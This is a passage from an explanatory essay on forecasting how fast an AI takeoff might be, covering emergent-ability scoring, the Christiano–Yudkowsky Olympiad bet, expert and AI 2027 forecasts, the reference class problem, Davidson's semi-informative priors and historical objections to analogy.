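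If an answer has ten parts and the model gets each right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^10.

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, after which performance improved. The same pattern appeared with less strict scoring.

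Scoring that gives no partial credit is sometimes appropriate, since a proof with one false step is invalid. If a job has 100 steps and nobody corrects mistakes, a system that gets 99% of steps right completes the job about 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it about 90% of the time. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that test results can jump without a jump inside the model, but this doesn't establish that the model's effects on the world would grow smoothly.

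### What a smooth record says about a threshold

People who expect a sudden takeoff generally think it will start in the future, when AI can improve itself or learn without human help. Smooth progress so far is therefore weaker evidence against them than it seems. Suppose someone thinks gradual and sudden takeoff are equally likely, and judges that progress so far had a 90% chance of looking this smooth if takeoff will be gradual and a 60% chance if it will be sudden. The smooth record should raise their probability of a gradual takeoff from 50% to 60%. The 90% and 60% figures are invented, but anyone who claims that the record settles the matter has to explain why progress before a sudden takeoff would have looked very different.

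The record is better evidence about how the field absorbs a new method. Reasoning models were a real change in technique, and they made progress on several measures two to three times as fast. But the first ones were only modestly better than earlier models, and competitors caught up within months. If the next change of method put one company decades ahead, its effect would be unlike that of reasoning models.

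Epoch AI suggests watching its index for the effects of self-improvement, which should appear as an acceleration. This would work best if self-improvement began gradually. If it took only weeks to get going, it might be over before anyone had tested the second or third model.

### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to turn their disagreement into predictions that would be settled before takeoff. Their clearest attempt concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. In late 2021 they estimated the probability that an AI system built before one of the contests up to 2025 would be able to win a gold medal at it within the usual time limits. Christiano settled on less than 8% and Yudkowsky on more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI system solving the hardest problem.

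In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, though they needed up to three days for some problems. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, the minimum for gold, within the time limits. Neither solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest, so Christiano's other forecast held up.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had asked a larger group a similar question in 2022. The table includes its results and shows each probability in bits of surprise, a standard score. Lower is better, and each extra bit means the forecaster thought the event half as likely.

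| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | More than 16% | Less than 2.6 bits |
| AI experts | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Christiano | Less than 8% | More than 3.6 bits |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on earlier, mostly political and economic, questions.

Yudkowsky's forecast beat Christiano's by at least one bit. An onlooker who thinks the question tested their views fairly should roughly double the odds they give Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Christiano had already said in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that if there was a gold medal, he would give Yudkowsky one bit of credit and might raise his own probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

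That seems a large change for one result. Gold requires reaching a cutoff score, and with one point fewer in 2025 neither company would have won it. The score rose from 28 to 35 between the two years, which is fast, but 28 was already a substantial score. The medal is good evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast mathematical ability would improve, but weaker evidence about whether the improvement was sudden. Yudkowsky also thought gold unlikely, and had mainly claimed that such things were harder to predict than Christiano believed.

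### Experts and scenario writers

Experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on other tests besides the Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also asked them to predict the best scores AI would reach by mid-2025 on three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long passages. Experts gave the actual results an average probability of 30%, and superforecasters gave them 12%. The four questions, including the one on the Olympiad, are a small sample, and errors on them are likely to be correlated, because a forecaster who misjudged the general trend would get all four wrong.

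*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, instead overestimated progress at first. It predicted that AI agents would solve 85% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of that year, but the best systems reached about 75%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's own forecasters judged that progress on their numerical measures had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the scenario's other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, events the scenario places in December 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

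By November 2026, readers of *AI 2027* disagreed about whether AI progress was ahead of the scenario or behind it. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding at Anthropic puts the speed-up of AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than a hundred.

Both can be right, because they concern different predictions. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, not to carry out projects alone. Research may therefore speed up well before AI can work unaided for months, which is closer to Christiano's view that weaker systems will have large effects early. If so, forecasters who expect faster research only once time horizons are very long will expect it too late.

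People close to the subject were also surprised. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking forecasters' calibration. Most of these concern test scores over a few years. They give some reason to distrust experts who expect slow progress on benchmarks, but no forecast of takeoff speed has resolved yet.

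### Expectations about takeoff speed

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive are a poor guide to how fast forecasters expect takeoff to be. AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the speed directly in its 2022 survey. The table gives their median probabilities for what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Outcome | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
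|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

So the typical respondent expected an enormous change, but probably not within two years. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, it asked about the argument that a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. A little over half of those who answered thought there was at least a roughly even chance that this argument was broadly right. The surveys predate reasoning models, and people who are expert in building AI aren't necessarily expert in forecasting its effects.

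The AI Futures Project expects a much faster sequence. In *AI 2027*, a system as good as the best human programmers appears in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by December. In the project's supporting analysis, such a system makes AI research about five times as fast, and one that matches the best researchers makes it 25 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twofold, is well below both figures. It measures the pace of improvement in models, which also depends on computing power and other inputs. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further gains over the next twelve months, but was not very confident in that conclusion.

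Toby Ord gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he reads OpenAI's published charts as showing that raising a model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80% took roughly 10,000 times as much of this training. Companies could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their spending. Once it is a large part, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run many times as expensive. *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument and predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows no slowdown yet, though the forecast period has another year left.

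The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that enlarging neural networks would not make them reliable or give them real understanding, and that they would need to be combined with systems that manipulate explicit symbols. The gains since then are strong evidence against a general wall, although the low reliability of OpenAI's agents fits part of his complaint. His view also allows for a sudden takeoff later, if present methods stall and someone then finds the kind of overlooked idea Ngo had in mind.

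## How should a forecaster choose among conflicting analogies?

AI's own record is too short to show how a takeoff would go, so forecasters have to decide how much to learn from older precedents that point in different directions. This is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. The Victorian logician John Venn discussed the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Mortality records would give one figure for Englishmen aged fifty and a much lower one for people with tuberculosis. Smith belongs to both groups and to many others, each with its own base rate, and a forecaster has to choose among them.

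Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, not just the one that defines it as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief, for example, still needs a reason to hold one degree of belief rather than another. Hájek proposes that we treat every probability as relative to some class or condition. Smith's chance of survival as a fifty-year-old Englishman then doesn't contradict his chance as someone with tuberculosis. But an insurer has to charge him a single price, so it still needs to know which figure to use.

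The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith, that might be Englishmen of about fifty with tuberculosis. For AI, the narrowest class is takeoffs of human-level AI, which has no members yet. Any class with members is broad enough that forecasters can dispute whether it applies to AI. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, as an insurer does. These tools can't solve it for a single case such as AI.

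### How the weights decide the answer

Suppose a forecaster decides that past inventions suggest a 10% chance of sudden change, growth transitions suggest 50%, and human evolution suggests 90%, then takes a weighted average of these hypothetical numbers.

| Weight on inventions | Weight on growth transitions | Weight on human evolution | Chance of sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 50% |
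| 80% | 10% | 10% | 22% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 78% |

The historical evidence is the same in every row, so the answer depends on how closely the forecaster thinks AI resembles each precedent, which was already the point in dispute.

Equal weights don't avoid the problem. If the forecaster splits inventions into ships, weapons and materials, each with a 10% chance, there are five classes instead of three, and equal weights now give 34%, although only the labels have changed.

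Yudkowsky calls arguments over conflicting analogies "reference class tennis". Hanson quotes him in *Foom Debate, Again* complaining that the possible analogies are unlimited and that everyone has a different one.

### Where the outside view has worked

The best-known case for the outside view comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s he was on a team in Israel writing a school course on decision-making. The team expected to finish in about two years but took eight. After the members gave their estimates, Kahneman asked a colleague how similar projects had gone. About 40% of those teams had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The colleague already knew this when he gave his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

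Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a correction in 1979. A forecaster starts with the average for similar cases, then moves towards their own estimate only as far as past forecasts of that kind have deserved. In a simple version,

corrected forecast = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

where *r* is the correlation between earlier forecasts and outcomes. If an editor expects a novel to sell 30,000 copies, similar novels average 10,000 and *r* is 0.4, the corrected forecast is 18,000. For AI takeoff, nobody knows the class average or *r*, because no takeoff has happened and no forecast of one has resolved.

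Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, applied the method to transport. In his sample of 258 projects, railways cost 45% more than planned on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Planners can add an allowance for such overruns to a new estimate. For Edinburgh's tram line, the allowance raised the estimate from about £320 million to £400 million, which the project was supposed to have only a one-in-five chance of exceeding. The outside view had moved the estimate in the right direction but by far too little, since the line eventually cost £776 million and was shorter than planned.

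Philip Tetlock's evidence covers a wider range of subjects. Between 2011 and 2015, his Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies, with questions about elections, treaties and conflicts. Volunteers given less than an hour of training, including advice to look for comparison classes, were roughly 10% more accurate than untrained volunteers. The training also taught other techniques, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the outside view alone.

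All this evidence concerns questions with many similar past cases or with answers that arrive soon. Planners have records of hundreds of railways, and most tournament questions resolved within about a year. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. Skill in such tournaments may not carry over to AI either, given that the superforecasters put AI's chance of Olympiad gold at 2.3%. The research is a good reason to look for base rates, but it doesn't show that three growth transitions or one evolutionary event will give a reliable one.

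### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff in 2008, they soon began arguing about how to make such a forecast. Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI system would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He believed Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. Hanson's main evidence was his series of growth modes, which he extended back to the first animal brains.

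Yudkowsky, in *The Weak Inside View*, asked why the earlier transitions had happened and whether the same causes were still at work. He pointed out that house prices rose for years and then fell without any great change in how the market worked. He gave Moore's law as a more relevant example. Human engineers, whose brains ran at the same speed throughout, produced the steady improvement in computer chips. If engineers could think a million times faster, he would expect faster progress, however regular the old trend had been. He called this a "weak" inside view because it gave only the direction of change, without a date or a growth rate.

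Hanson told Yudkowsky there was a probability of between a quarter and a half that the sequence of growth modes wouldn't continue roughly as before. They agreed that long-term trends are suggestive of the future, but not strongly so.

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson rejected the choice between superficial comparisons and deep causes, arguing that which features matter depends on the question. We need a hammer's length and weight to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. He thought the concepts economists use to study innovation and growth were the right ones for AI, because thousands of researchers had tested them on many different events over decades, whereas Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had largely worked out for himself.

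Yudkowsky replied that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together nearly assumes the conclusion. He compared two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. We can observe that other people who drank it died, or we can know what the poison does to nerves and muscles, which would give the right answer even if nobody had ever drunk it. He thought forecasting AI required the second kind of reasoning, because no earlier process had put so much of its output into improving itself.

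Yudkowsky's example of a break with the past was the first molecule that could copy itself. For billions of years nothing of the kind had existed, so no trend could have predicted plants and animals. The example shows that extrapolation can fail completely, but not that causal reasoning would have done better. Yudkowsky admitted that he probably wouldn't have foreseen what the molecule would lead to. He also had trouble thinking of a historical case in which the two methods had clearly disagreed, so there was no record of which one is usually right.

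Hanson's concepts have a track record, but it comes mostly from economists' studies of economies in which people did the research. Yudkowsky's causal argument addresses the change that matters most, but it's harder to check. A forecaster can learn from both by using the economists' concepts and asking which of the economists' findings depended on human researchers. The models of software improvement discussed earlier are an example of this approach, since they replace a human workforce with one that grows as software improves.

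### Several methods under one name

*Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that the term "outside view" was doing more harm than good among people who forecast AI. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but people had started to use it for other methods too, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses still involved a reference class. The other methods can be useful, but Tetlock's results don't support them just because they share a name with reference-class forecasting.

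He also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on fewer cases and a looser similarity. By this standard, Sempere's survey of 50 technologies uses a reference class, while Hanson's growth modes and the gap between humans and chimpanzees are analogies. Roodman's curve is a trend extrapolation, although Roodman calls it an outside view and contrasts it with the "inside view" that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. That second forecast also extends a trend, the steady growth of rich countries since 1820. The two forecasts therefore disagree about whether to extend the last ten thousand years or the last two hundred, which the labels "inside" and "outside" don't make clear.

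Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far. One reviewer found the broad distinction valuable and said people misuse plenty of good terms, such as "truth". Another still distinguished arguments that look for patterns from arguments about mechanisms, but agreed that the term "outside view" made Hanson's case sound stronger than it was. Kokotajlo stood by his advice, but a forecaster can keep the term and still follow the most useful part by stating which cases they counted and how many there were.

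### Davidson's four reference classes

Kokotajlo's example of good practice was Tom Davidson's report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which shows how it combines several reference classes. Davidson asks what chance of AGI by 2036 would be reasonable for someone who knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it hadn't yet succeeded.

He starts with a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If we treat every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely at first, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). After 64 years of failure by 2020, the chance is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But the same rule gives an absurd 50% chance that researchers would have built AGI in their first year.

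Davidson therefore chooses the first-year chance himself. In his preferred version, a first-year chance of 1/*N* becomes 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. If the first-year chance is 1/300, the chance for 2021 is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. He uses four reference classes to choose *N*. The third column below shows the result of his formula for each one.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson finds it |
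|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300, but possibly 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 4%, but possibly 0.5% to 12% | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat |
| Other high-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% | Weakly |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least |

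The conjectures have the best data but are probably the least like AGI. Davidson has very few examples of technologies that transformed society, and his list of ambitious technologies contains only successes, so he adjusts for that. He combines the four analogies by judgement, because he didn't find a precise formula useful, and settles on a first-year chance of AGI between 1/1,000 and 1/100.

He also tries counting researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so on these measures much more of the total effort would fall between 2020 and 2036. This raises the central estimate from 4% to 8% using working years and 15% using computing power. His overall estimate is about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

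A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's report, called his method useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial". Someone pointed out in reply that Davidson relaxes this assumption, and that most of the result comes from the first-trial probability and the reference classes used to set it. This defends the mathematics, but it also confirms that the answer depends mainly on judgements about how similar AI research is to the cases in those classes. Davidson says so himself, and expects other people using his method to get different results.

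Davidson's 8% estimate leaves out everything researchers know about what AI systems can do. He intended it as a starting point, to be revised with other evidence. It also forecasts when AGI will arrive, not how suddenly. A forecaster could treat takeoff speed the same way by listing the classes, stating what each one implies and saying how much weight it should get. Other people could then dispute a particular weight instead of the whole conclusion.

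### Two tests for an analogy

Philosophers of science have asked when a similarity between two things justifies a prediction. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse separated the similarities between two cases from the causal relations within each. Sound and light both reflect, for instance, but we can use sound to predict something new about light only if we have reason to think that similar processes connect the properties of each. Paul Bartha developed this idea in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He requires that the shared features be clearly connected to the predicted one in the known case, that there be some reason to think the connection could hold in the new case, and that no known difference would break it.

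A famous bad analogy by the philosopher Thomas Reid shows why these requirements matter. In 1785 he argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, turn on their axes and are subject to gravity. Adding more similarities of this kind wouldn't strengthen the argument, since orbiting the Sun doesn't produce life by itself. We now know that the other planets also lack things most life on Earth depends on, such as a breathable atmosphere.

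The table applies the tests to four of the precedents for AI.

| Precedent and prediction | Is there a causal link? | Difference that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: a large jump in capability | Yes, a new source of energy and a critical mass | Nobody has identified either one's equivalent in AI |
| Farming and industry: faster economic growth | Plausible, if more output leads to more ideas | AI workers need chips and power instead of food and land |
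| Electricity: decades before large economic effects | Yes, owners had to rebuild their factories | AI may help with the rebuilding |
| Human evolution: a small change brings great power | Disputed, because culture may explain most of it | Developers aim for useful systems, but evolution didn't |

Electricity is the best analogy for predictions about AI that still needs people to reorganise their work around it. For a system that could do all the reorganising itself, the difference in the last column may outweigh the similarities. The nuclear weapons analogy has an equally clear causal explanation, but that explanation depends on the physics of fission. This analogy would become much stronger if researchers found that some AI ability appeared only above a critical level.

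The tests also show that the precedents conflict less than the weighted average implied. The nuclear analogy concerns what a technology can do, the growth analogy world output, and the electrical analogy how long organisations take to adapt. AI could leap in ability and still take twenty years to change most workplaces. Averaging a 10% chance of one event with a 50% chance of another doesn't give the probability of either. Before choosing weights, a forecaster should make sure every class bears on the same question.

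### Objections from the study of history

Other critics doubt that history has patterns steady enough to extrapolate. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about history and technological change. They argue that people who expect a transformation have to assume that the historical process stays much the same over very long periods, that machines can be intelligent, and that technology will keep growing exponentially.

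Forecasts that assume a curve will keep its shape can fail badly. In the early 1900s the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output doubled at regular intervals and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from this pattern. He later extended the law to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, has also relied on curves, but prefers S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United States it has reached about 92%.

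This objection is strongest against forecasts that extend a curve, such as Roodman's, and it applies equally to anyone who expects growth to stay near 2% because it has done so for two centuries. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky, who expects AI to break the old patterns by changing what causes progress.

Fisher and Severini go further and suggest that the underlying questions may never be fully answerable. Later evidence partly supports them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and rarely over present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagreed about how fast AI's abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from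 a failure. Both used analogies. LeCun said that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy compared permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine.

One podcast isn't a representative sample of experts, and the reasons its guests give may not be their actual reasons. But a disagreement about causes is more hopeful than one about philosophy, because researchers can test some causal claims, such as whether a chip shortage would hold back automated research.

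In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May concluded that American foreign policymakers tended to seize on the first analogy that came to mind, without looking for others or checking whether it fitted. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, for example, President Truman thought of the aggression that democracies had failed to stop in the 1930s.

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Most of President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam to Korea, where intervention had saved the South. George Ball, who opposed the war, compared it to the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He listed differences between Vietnam and Korea, such as South Vietnam's weak government, but failed to persuade the others.

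Khong argued that the Korean analogy shaped the advisers' choices as well as helping to justify them, since the memory of China entering that war made them wary of attacking North Vietnam too strongly. An analogy can therefore mislead people who sincerely believe it. AI forecasters face this danger, and they may also pick analogies that fit what they already believe. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff will naturally find nuclear weapons more relevant than electric motors. One safeguard is to choose the reference classes and their weights before working out what they imply. Another is to ask whether the same analogy would seem as convincing if it supported the opposite conclusion.

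### "It will be gradual" and "nobody can say"

People who reject an analogy for sudden change may conclude either that change will be gradual or that we can't tell from the past whether it will be. Fisher and Severini find both conclusions among sceptics. Modis makes long-range forecasts himself and disagrees with the optimists about the shape of the curve. The philosopher Margaret Boden doubts that long-range forecasts of technology are worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu limits his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

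Showing that AI is unlike a nuclear weapon removes one reason to expect a jump, but it doesn't provide a reason to expect gradual change. Someone who predicts a gradual takeoff needs separate evidence, such as the history of electricity or the smooth record of AI so far, and has to defend it against the same tests.

Someone who thinks nobody can say whether transformative AI will arrive suddenly or gradually should doubt a confident forecast of gradual change as much as one of sudden change. In the earlier illustration, dropping human evolution and weighting the other two classes equally lowers the chance of sudden change from 50% to 30%, while dropping inventions instead raises it to 70%. A critic who rejects all three classes has no estimate from history and can't treat gradual change as the default.
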